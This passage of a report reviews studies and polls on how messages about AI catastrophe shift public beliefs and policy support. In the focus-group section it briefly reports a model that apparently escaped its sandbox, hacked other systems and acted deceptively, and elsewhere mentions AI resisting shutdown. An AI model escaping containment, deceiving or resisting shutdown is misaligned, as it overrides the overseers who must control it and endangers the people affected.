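To check that a single reading session could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of three published articles on catastrophic risks. One excerpt warned that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The researchers analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data fit a change ten times better than no change. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence of a change, but the change itself may be small.

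After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively (Bayes factor 147,324) and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). The second result is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests, because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and the analysis did not compare these readers with anyone else. The later questions may themselves have prompted more pessimistic answers.

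The eight-page packet on catastrophe clearly made people gloomier about AI, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether it also made them more likely to expect a loss of control. The questions about control, such as whether humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off, were close to the packet's subject.

### What arguments do to a probability

AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, has tested whether arguments change the public's estimates of AI risk. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes its four small polls of about 570 people in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a second estimate.

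The arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals, will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the systems competent enough to achieve them, so AI will end up controlling the future. A counterargument listed below it is that AI may not tend to have bad goals.

In the first poll, which included the counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 gave the same answer. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. AI Impacts left the counterarguments out of the main poll of 500 people. About 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3%. A gap at least that large, roughly 100 people against 75, would occur by chance about once in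 14 tries, so it is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone.

AI Impacts concludes that the counterarguments probably caused the difference between the polls. That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned people to see them or not, and the first poll was tiny. People might also respond differently if each counterargument came with a reply.

The polls also included a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. Some may not have read carefully, or may have rated how convincing the claim about music was. Either way, a high rating for "compelling" is poor evidence that an argument made anyone think AI is dangerous. The decoy did rank third from bottom at raising estimates of the risk, which is closer to what one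 would hope.

The text about expert opinion was the least successful at raising estimates. According to a comment on the post, it gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Participants' own first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so a reader who took the experts seriously had reason to lower their estimate. A campaigner would count that as a failure, but the text might be the most successful in the set if success means bringing readers closer to the range of expert opinion.

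People who chose from buttons gave substantially lower estimates than people who typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because two of the buttons read "<1%" and "1–5%". An average change of 1.3% looks even less impressive when the answer format can affect estimates this much.

The Harvard talk seems to have had a much larger effect, but the rise in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, people chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

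These people also heard far more than a short message. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the argument of his and Yudkowsky's book, then discussed objections with a moderator for 35 minutes and took questions for another 13. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This fits the idea that newcomers are easiest to persuade, but two changed estimates are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

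The survey had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the report on his own talk. Anonymity reduced but could not remove the pressure to please him. About 180 people attended, and roughly half of them are missing from the results. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their estimates are a poor guide to what they actually expected to happen.

Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed with the 22-word statement on priorities, so agreement could rise by at most 7 percentage points. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Agreement with the statement was the closest the survey came to measuring policy support.

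### Single victims and a real incident

Psychologists have long known that people often respond more strongly to one person in need than to many. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of this idea, which Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. The researchers wrote stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers showed one story to each of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

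Concern rose after every story, and slightly more after those about individuals. The difference of 0.06 points was statistically significant but very small on any ordinary rating scale. The researchers attribute it to vividness, because people found the stories about individuals more vivid and the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for that. But they did not vary vividness separately, so people who were more worried by a story may have called it vivid for that reason.

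The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. Unlike the others, which came from the news, it described an imaginary future event. So a writer can raise concern about a catastrophe by inventing a victim, but the study gives no evidence that readers would learn how likely such an attack is. The researchers say they take no position on whether more concern is good, and mention that the television series *Chernobyl* may have caused too much concern about nuclear power.

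A real event may be more persuasive than an invented one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the firm held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. The July script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

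Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model from OpenAI had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer saw warnings of future catastrophe as scaremongering.

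The incident is worth knowing about because it shows that a system can break out of the limits people set for it, but it does not show that such a system could kill everyone. Participants who drew that conclusion from it had to supply much of the reasoning themselves. Several drew on films, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, although the script had encouraged this by mentioning Hollywood.

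Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. The finding is worth testing in an experiment but is weak evidence on its own. The July groups offer one useful example of policy support that did not depend on worry. Participants backed all six proposed policies, such as government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

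### Which message comes last?

Existential risk ranked last of six themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), the most discouraging result for anyone who wants to warn the public about extinction. The study aimed to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each theme: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times. Jobs ranked first, followed by children.

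This method produces a ranking, so one theme had to come last even if all 18 messages worked. A message about extinction could increase someone's support for regulation and still rank below a message about their job. The survey also recorded what people found compelling without testing whether they would act on it, for example by signing a petition.

Each theme had only three messages, so one low-scoring message could pull down a theme's average. The mental health theme did poorly largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have had an average score. The low score for existential risk may be more reliable, since it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

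Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, even though they also remind people of death.

### Why some readers rejected the 22-word statement

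None of these tests shows what people think a short message means. The nearest evidence is from 2023, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with the *Statement on AI Risk* and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed.

The most common objection, raised by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Many mentioned nuclear war and pandemics, which are in the statement, and others mentioned climate change, which is not. Another 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it was not a threat yet. The categories overlap because one answer could raise several objections.

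Rethink Priorities points out that people who object to the comparison with nuclear war may still think AI is dangerous. A pollster would be wrong to count them as unconcerned. The comparison may still be worth keeping, because it makes clear that the statement is about something much worse than job losses.

Some of the objections rested on mistakes about AI. About 9% of those who disagreed said AI would remain under human control, and some reasoned that it cannot do anything its programmers did not tell it to do. The agent that ignored the coin in its game is a simple counterexample. Another 5% thought AI could not cause harm, typically because it has no feelings or consciousness. The statement does not explain how AI could cause harm, so it could not correct either mistake.

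People may have partly invented these explanations after the fact. The researchers also did not formally analyse the answers of people who agreed, many of whom just repeated that AI was a risk. Someone who agreed because of *The Terminator* would have misunderstood the statement as badly as someone who disagreed because they thought computers only follow instructions.

### Why the results differ

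The low ranking of extinction messages seems to contradict the headline experiments and the Harvard talk, where warnings of extinction did change people's answers. This is probably because Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read a warning with people who had not, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared one warning with another.

The results on messengers are harder to reconcile. Warnings from chief executives failed with conservatives in the focus groups, and the argument from expert opinion ranked last in the AI Impacts polls. But Brodeur and colleagues found that attributing a text to a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. People may be more suspicious of chief executives, who sell the product, than of scientists or journalists. The argument from expert opinion may have done poorly because of the number in it, not because of its source.

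In the first AI Impacts poll, counterarguments were associated with a fall in estimates, but estimates rose at Harvard, where a moderator raised objections for half an hour. The results may differ because the Harvard speaker could answer each objection, or because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Another possible explanation is a demand effect, in which participants want to give the expected answer.

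Demand effects are most likely when people answer the same question before and after a warning, because they can easily guess which way their answer is supposed to move. This applies to the Harvard survey, the Doomsday packet, the AI Impacts polls and the general rise in concern after Ward's stories. The pressure does not seem overwhelming, since 65% of people in the main AI Impacts poll did not change their answer. Ward's comparison between two kinds of story is less vulnerable to this problem than the overall rise, because both groups went through the same procedure. A comparison group that reads nothing, as in the headline experiments, doesn't remove the problem completely, because only the people who read a warning can guess its purpose.

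Conflicts of interest are a concern in several cases, though they do not always favour the result one would expect. Soares had an obvious interest in the success of his own talk. Engagious calls its preferred script "pro-safety" and dismisses the rival script's arguments as weak. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, count themselves among people already alarmed by extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that others are unmoved by it. But they favour campaigns about jobs and children as a route to stronger regulation, and their result supports that strategy.

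### Nobody tested accuracy

The table shows which of the four outcomes each study measured. It leaves out Rethink Priorities, which asked for reasons and did not test the effect of a message.

| Message | People | Knowledge | Probability | Worry | Policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about extinction, present harms or benefits | 10,800 | No | Yes | Not in main results | Not in main results |
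| Articles on benefits or risks | 3,036 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Texts on AI and the environment | 2,142 | Self-rating only | No | No | Yes |
| Doomsday packet | 97 | Only to exclude readers | Agreement that humans may lose control | No | No |
| Written arguments | About 570 | Self-rating only | Yes | No | No |
| Stories about victims | 1,794 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harvard talk | 89 | No | Yes | No | Global priority only |
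| Ranking of 18 messages | 1,063 | No | No | No | Stated motivation to act |
| Focus groups | Not given | No | No | Impressions only | Impressions only |

No study measured whether a message improved what people knew about catastrophic AI risk. None tested participants before and after a message on whether superintelligence exists, how AI might cause a catastrophe, or whether experts agree. The two that collected numerical probabilities, the AI Impacts polls and the Harvard survey, measured which way the answers moved but did not define what a better answer would be.

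Hou and colleagues came closest to testing knowledge. They asked nine comprehension questions about each packet and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven right. Of the 100 people who read the Doomsday packet, 97 passed, so ordinary readers can understand a long text about catastrophe. But participants took the test right after each article, when they could still remember the wording, and nobody had taken it beforehand. Passing it does not show that they learned anything lasting, or that what they read was true.

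AI Impacts asked people whether they understood the argument they had read, and Brodeur and colleagues asked how well informed they felt about AI and the environment. People who had read any of the environmental texts rated themselves as less informed than people who had read nothing, by about four to five points on a 100-point scale. They may have become confused or realized the subject was more complicated than they had thought, and the latter would count as progress.

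At Harvard, by contrast, people became more confident in their estimates after the talk. The rise was largest, at 0.80 points on a five-point scale, among those who had known little about the subject. The report on the talk treats this as a sign of greater clarity. It could equally be the false sense of understanding that people get from an easy explanation, and only a test of what they had learned could show which it was.

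## What does the public now believe about AI catastrophe, and what policy does it want?

Most Americans now see some risk that AI could destroy humanity, and large majorities want the government to set safety rules. Far fewer say extinction is likely, or that companies should stop developing AI. Several pollsters asked about the danger in September 2026, in the weeks after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. They asked different questions, which probably explains some of the differences between their headlines.

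### Similar opinions, different headlines

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival.

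Two polls from earlier in the year produced much lower figures. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens how concerned they were that AI could end the human race. The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters to measure how many thought extinction was likely, as reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

| Poll, all 2026 | Subject of the question | Answer | Share |
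|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico, September | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| YouGov, March–April | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity would go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

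The bus driver who saw the poster puts the chance of extinction in his lifetime at 5% and worries about it a good deal, so Quinnipiac and YouGov would both count him among the worried. He might well call a 5% chance of everyone dying a moderate risk, which would put him in Politico's 63%. But he would not call it likely, so The Argument would count him among the unworried. If all Americans thought as he does, the first three polls could report 100% and The Argument's could report 0%.

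Quinnipiac's wording is also the easiest to agree with, because it contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially", and because AI could threaten human survival without ending it. The stronger answers in the two September polls nearly match, with 38% of Quinnipiac's sample "very concerned" and 37% of Politico's choosing "significant" or "almost certain". Most of the gap between the headline figures comes from the milder answers, "somewhat concerned" (35%) and "moderate" (26%).

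The 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain are much more pessimistic than most experts. Fewer than one in ten of the AI researchers surveyed in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 50% or more. It is harder to say that the 63% are exaggerating, because a researcher who gave the median answer of 5% could also call that a moderate risk.

News sites then turned a question about risk into a statement about feelings. The headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) replaced "see a risk" with "fear". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used a stronger word and left the end of humanity out of the headline. When YouGov let people choose words for how they felt about advances in AI that spring, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". That last share may have risen by September,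 but Politico's question was about risk and could not measure fear.

Some of the differences in the table may be due to events rather than question wording, since the two lowest figures are also the oldest. Only asking the same question at different times can distinguish the two effects. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race in late 2024, compared with YouGov's 45% in spring 2026. Concern was therefore probably rising before Hubinger's warning. It was also higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, though such self-assessments are not always accurate.

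### How likely is "likely"?

Polls about extinction rarely attach numbers to their answers, and people seem to use "likely" loosely. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. Nuclear weapons seemed at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity to 70% of them, and an act of God to 62%. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, the share who gave this answer for both was at least

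70% + 62% − 100% = 32%.

These people can't have meant that nuclear war and an act of God were each more likely than not to end humanity, unless they expected God to act through a nuclear war. Humanity can end only once, so the two chances would add up to more than 100%. The respondents probably meant something closer to "this could really happen". In the same poll, 44% gave the same answer about AI and 25% about an alien invasion. The Argument's 27% may reflect equally loose answers, in which case even the most cautious figure in the table overstates how many people expect extinction.

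The 2023 poll also found that one person in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. So some of the measured concern about AI is general anxiety that didn't come from messages about AI and wouldn't go away if those messages improved.

Two polls from 2026 show a similar oddity. In February and March, 41% told YouGov they were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI, even though AI is a technology and concern about technology in general should be at least as high. The difference is small enough to be chance, but AI researchers were inconsistent in the same way when they gave a higher probability to losing control of AI than to an AI catastrophe of any kind.

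### Do people act as if they believed it?

Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll listed AI as one of their top two issues. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, nearly all (25% of the whole sample) left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2% who gave both answers and 4% who ranked AI highly for some other reason. The share who made AI a top issue was therefore

2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7% among voters who thought extinction likely, and

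4 ÷ 73 ≈ 5% among everyone else.

The underlying figures are rounded, so the true difference could be zero. Expecting humanity to end seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters treated AI as a priority.

Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move very fast. He cites abortion as a precedent. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to it was unpopular, but not how badly this would hurt Republicans once it happened. The Argument's poll offers some support for his explanation. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, and the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, where AI already does the most.

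The headline's "don't care" is still unfair. Voters' top issues are the ones that help them choose between candidates, so someone who fears extinction from AI but thinks neither party would handle it better could sensibly vote on food prices instead. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which few people gave either party an advantage on AI.

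People can also use AI every day and consistently fear catastrophe, because the chatbot that drafts their emails is not the system they fear, and giving it up would not make that system less likely. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier survey from March, found that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Familiarity did not reassure the frequent users, although the gap may reflect age, with younger people both using AI more and worrying more.

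People's fears are harder to reconcile with what they expect AI to be able to do. In the spring, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at 22 tasks and how it would compare in ten years. The answers hardly changed. For creating software, 34% thought AI was already better than professionals, and 37% thought it would be in ten years. The figures were 26% and 28% for scientific research, and 12% and 14% for running a business. People expected more progress in diagnosing illness, where the share rose from 22% to 31%, but there was no task at which a majority expected AI to be better than professionals.

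A superintelligence would be better at nearly all of them. In the same poll, 54% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so "eventually". Some may have had a date after 2036 in mind. Others may fear that people will misuse AI, which doesn't require superintelligence. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents that act on their own. But none of the polls can rule out that many people have accepted the conclusion that AI could end humanity without having accepted the premise that it will become far more capable.

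### Liberals and conservatives move apart

Both political camps used to be about equally worried about human extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares levels of worry in 2023 and September 2026.

| Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 2023 | September 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
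| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |

The rise among liberals is too large to be sampling error. If each poll included about 300 liberals, as a typical sample of 1,100 might, the margin of error on the change would be about eight points. The one-point fall among conservatives could easily be sampling error.

One explanation is that voters follow party cues instead of judging the content of the messages. Few voters can judge whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off, but most know which politicians they trust. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, while several of the best-known politicians who want to slow AI down, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, are on the left. A voter could reduce all this to "our side is worried about AI" or "their side is panicking", a simple gist that includes no understanding of AI itself.

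The best evidence for this explanation is that the parties disagree far more when a question names a politician. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from mid-September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans gave safety priority over innovation in AI, a gap of seven points. When asked about Trump's handling of AI policy, 86% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans disapproved, a gap of 68 points. However, people may judge a president's AI policy by their opinion of the president and still form their own views about AI.

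The timing of the split fits the explanation less well. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more concerned group since 2021. By early 2026, Democrats were nine points more likely than Republicans to worry that a technology would end humanity, so the gap on extinction was probably opening before the September warning. Some polls also don't show a wide gap. In Politico's, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

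How much the parties differ also depends on which concerns pollsters ask about. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". But Clearer Thinking, which combined 16 concerns about AI, found that political alignment had no significant effect on the total. All the personal characteristics in that analysis together explained only 8% of the variation in concern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center likewise calls concern about AI bipartisan. The parties may differ mostly over the gravest dangers, and much less over everyday ones.

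Other explanations fit YouGov's two pairs of numbers equally well. YouGov did not follow the same people, so some worried people may have started to call themselves liberal since 2023. Liberals may have read more about AI, or may distrust the companies and the administration that now oversee it. They may also see less of AI's benefits because they use it less. YouGov (2026) reported in March that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. But this last explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2023 finding that frequent users worried more.

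The partisan split also doesn't show which side has understood the risk better. On either side, someone who examined the evidence would give the same answer as someone who copied a politician from their party. To tell them apart, researchers could show people the same warning with a Democrat's name on it, a Republican's name or none, then ask how concerned they are and how AI might cause the harm. If the name changed people's concern but their explanations of the harm were equally poor whichever version they saw, that would be good evidence that they were responding to the name rather than to a better understanding of the risk.

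### Slow down or stop?

Support for halting AI development varies from 30% to almost two-thirds, depending on what else people can choose.

The highest figure for a pause comes from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. In autumn 2025 it reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. When Politico's pollsters offered two options, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said it should continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted them to slow down.

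Quinnipiac's two groups add up to 77%, so public support for rapid development remains low. Many people who choose a pause over full-speed development would apparently prefer something in between. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded in mid-September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In the Associated Press poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, which is compatible with wanting either to slow it or to stop it.

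A campaigner could accurately quote a poll in which most Americans support a pause, and an industry lobbyist could accurately quote one in which most do not want to stop. A politician could not learn from either what voters would think of a particular pause with a set length, an exemption for medical research and an economic cost.

Support for safety rules is much less sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In May, Fox News reported that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In YouGov's spring poll, 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27% somewhat more.

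These majorities are large, but the questions ask people to give up very little. Slower development is a small sacrifice for someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also wanted the government to minimise environmental harm and grow the economy. People could rate all of these goals as important, but a government would have to choose between them. People did not rate every goal so highly, since only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China.

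### Do worry and distrust explain the support?

It would be natural to assume that people want rules because they fear extinction, but many supporters of regulation do not fear it. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% wanted more regulation and 45% were concerned about AI ending the human race. The share who wanted more regulation without that concern was therefore at least

75% − 45% = 30%.

In the same poll, 81% were concerned about misleading deepfakes, 81% about the erosion of privacy and 80% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. These concerns probably explain why people want rules, and someone who already wants rules because of deepfakes doesn't need a message about extinction to persuade them.

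People who are very worried about AI don't always want the most drastic policy. Quinnipiac found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about human survival and 30% favoured stopping, so at least 8% were very concerned but did not want to stop. The true share is probably higher, because many less worried people may also have chosen to stop.

People who see more risk from AI seem somewhat more likely to support restricting it. In Politico's poll, Harris voters were ten points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, and 14 points more likely to want a pause (58% against 44%). But the two groups differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that perceived risk causes support for a pause. In the Georgia State University experiment, reading an article about AI risks slightly raised support for federal regulation. This is better evidence of cause, although few of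 the risks the article described were catastrophic.

Distrust of AI companies may matter as much as fear of the technology. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone who distrusts those leaders has a reason to want independent standards even if they dismiss the risk of extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide how advanced AI develops, and the companies ranked fourth.

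People can also believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it. About half of Politico's sample thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. A chief executive's warning, if the public believes it, may therefore strengthen the case for taking decisions away from that executive. None of these polls shows how much of the support for regulation comes from distrust, because the published totals do not show whether the people who distrust the companies are the ones who want regulation.

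### Turning a slogan into a law

"Superintelligence" works in a slogan because readers can fill in the meaning themselves, but a law banning it has to specify which systems companies may not build. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

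The bill has good reason to cover precursors. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the bill's supporters fear, a regulator can't wait until a company has built one and then test it. The law has to stop the work before a system becomes superintelligent. But the earlier it stops the work, the more ordinary systems it will catch. The magazine Reason made this complaint in November, in an article whose headline says that the ban "would criminalize today's AI".

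YouGov's list of 22 tasks can illustrate the difficulty of setting a legal threshold. A law could define a superintelligent system as one that beats professionals at 20 of the tasks and a precursor as one that beats them at eight, and ban both. Lawyers would argue about whether a system must beat the average surgeon or the best one, and about who judges stand-up comedy. A precursor threshold of eight might already ban systems that millions of people use for translation and weather forecasts. With a threshold of 19, a company might go from a legal system to a banned one in a single round of training, before any inspector arrived. Experts could argue for any number in between, and the slogan doesn't indicate which to choose.

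Polls on superintelligence do not settle whether the public would support such a law. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. 58% of respondents opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The survey is better than most because all respondents saw the same definition. But it asked about superintelligence itself and not about its precursors. Some of the 58% might change their minds if they learned that a ban would also cover the assistant on their phone.

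Reason also reported that Casar had called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Inspectors can look for an activity like this more easily than for a level of intelligence. The ban would still have to define which uses it covers, because an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a fault in a training program is also using AI to build AI.

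### The votes on data centres

The clearest votes on AI in 2026 were about data centres, the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI. On 3 November, people in ten American states voted on measures to restrict them. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

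Catastrophe messages probably played at most a small part in opposition to AI data centres. Opposition was already high six months before Hubinger's warning, when 65% of respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use (Texas Scorecard, 2026). Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, describes fear of extinction and hostility to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition". A local ban would also do little for someone worried about extinction, because the company could build in the next county.

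The stated reasons do not rule out some influence. People may mention water because it sounds more reasonable at a planning meeting than the end of the world, and someone who dislikes AI may be quicker to believe that a data centre will raise the bills. Comparing these votes with votes on a factory that uses as much electricity and water would help test this. If voters rejected data centres more often, some of their opposition would be about AI, though it could be about jobs or deepfakes rather than extinction.

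Here too, the level of opposition depends on the question. The Annenberg survey found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, compared with Quinnipiac's 65%. But Annenberg counted people who were neutral, who made up 30% of the sample. Just 21% were in favour, so opponents still outnumbered supporters by more than two to one.

The ballot measures concerned a specific decision about a specific place, unlike most survey questions about AI. Voters could judge a water supply they use every day without knowing how a neural network works. Campaigners against the risk of extinction from AI have no equally concrete proposal to put on a local ballot, which may help explain why so many people tell pollsters that AI could end humanity but so few vote on the issue.

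### Bad law or no law?

Critics of alarming messages say that they lead to bad laws, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a fair example. The bill centres on "superintelligence", a frightening word with no agreed boundary, and according to Reason it would cover ordinary products. People who have learned only that AI might kill everyone cannot be expected to notice this problem. But the bill has not passed, and drafting is supposed to expose such faults. Casar's narrower proposal suggests that lawmakers can refine a broad demand, although he may have had other reasons for it.

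Critics of reassurance make the opposite complaint, that it produces no law at all. Voters have repeatedly told pollsters that they want rules. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most want new regulations and think their government takes the risks too lightly. Trump met the leaders of AI companies at the end of September, but Mousicos wrote a month later that no federal AI law had followed. Anyone who thinks the danger is real can reasonably argue that calm messages have made this delay easier to defend.

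But the administration's stated reason for resisting a slowdown is that China would gain an advantage, not that AI is safe. Politicians also risk little by not acting, since only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Either reason could keep Congress from acting even if nobody had ever reassured the public.

There is hardly any evidence that any particular message caused or prevented a law. The superintelligence bill uses the campaigners' word and appeared in the same month as Hubinger's warning, but this does not show that either persuaded its sponsors. The polls measured what people believed but not which messages they had seen. To trace a message's influence on a law, researchers would need drafts of the bill, interviews with the staff who wrote it, or an experiment that sent different briefings to randomly chosen legislators and tracked their votes.

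## How should a short message about AI risk be written and tested?

People who write about AI for the public give each other conflicting advice. Some want to state the worst outcome bluntly, some to start with jobs and children, some to teach the argument in detail, and some to give fewer warnings. Most of their evidence is about what persuades people rather than what leaves them with accurate beliefs.

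### State the worst outcome plainly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), describes a halt as the only scenario its researchers examined that did not carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI's communications strategy (2024) gives three reasons for saying this bluntly. Many people at other organisations agree in private but soften the message in public, so hardly anyone hears the candid version. Audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. And a mild warning will not motivate anyone to accept something so drastic.

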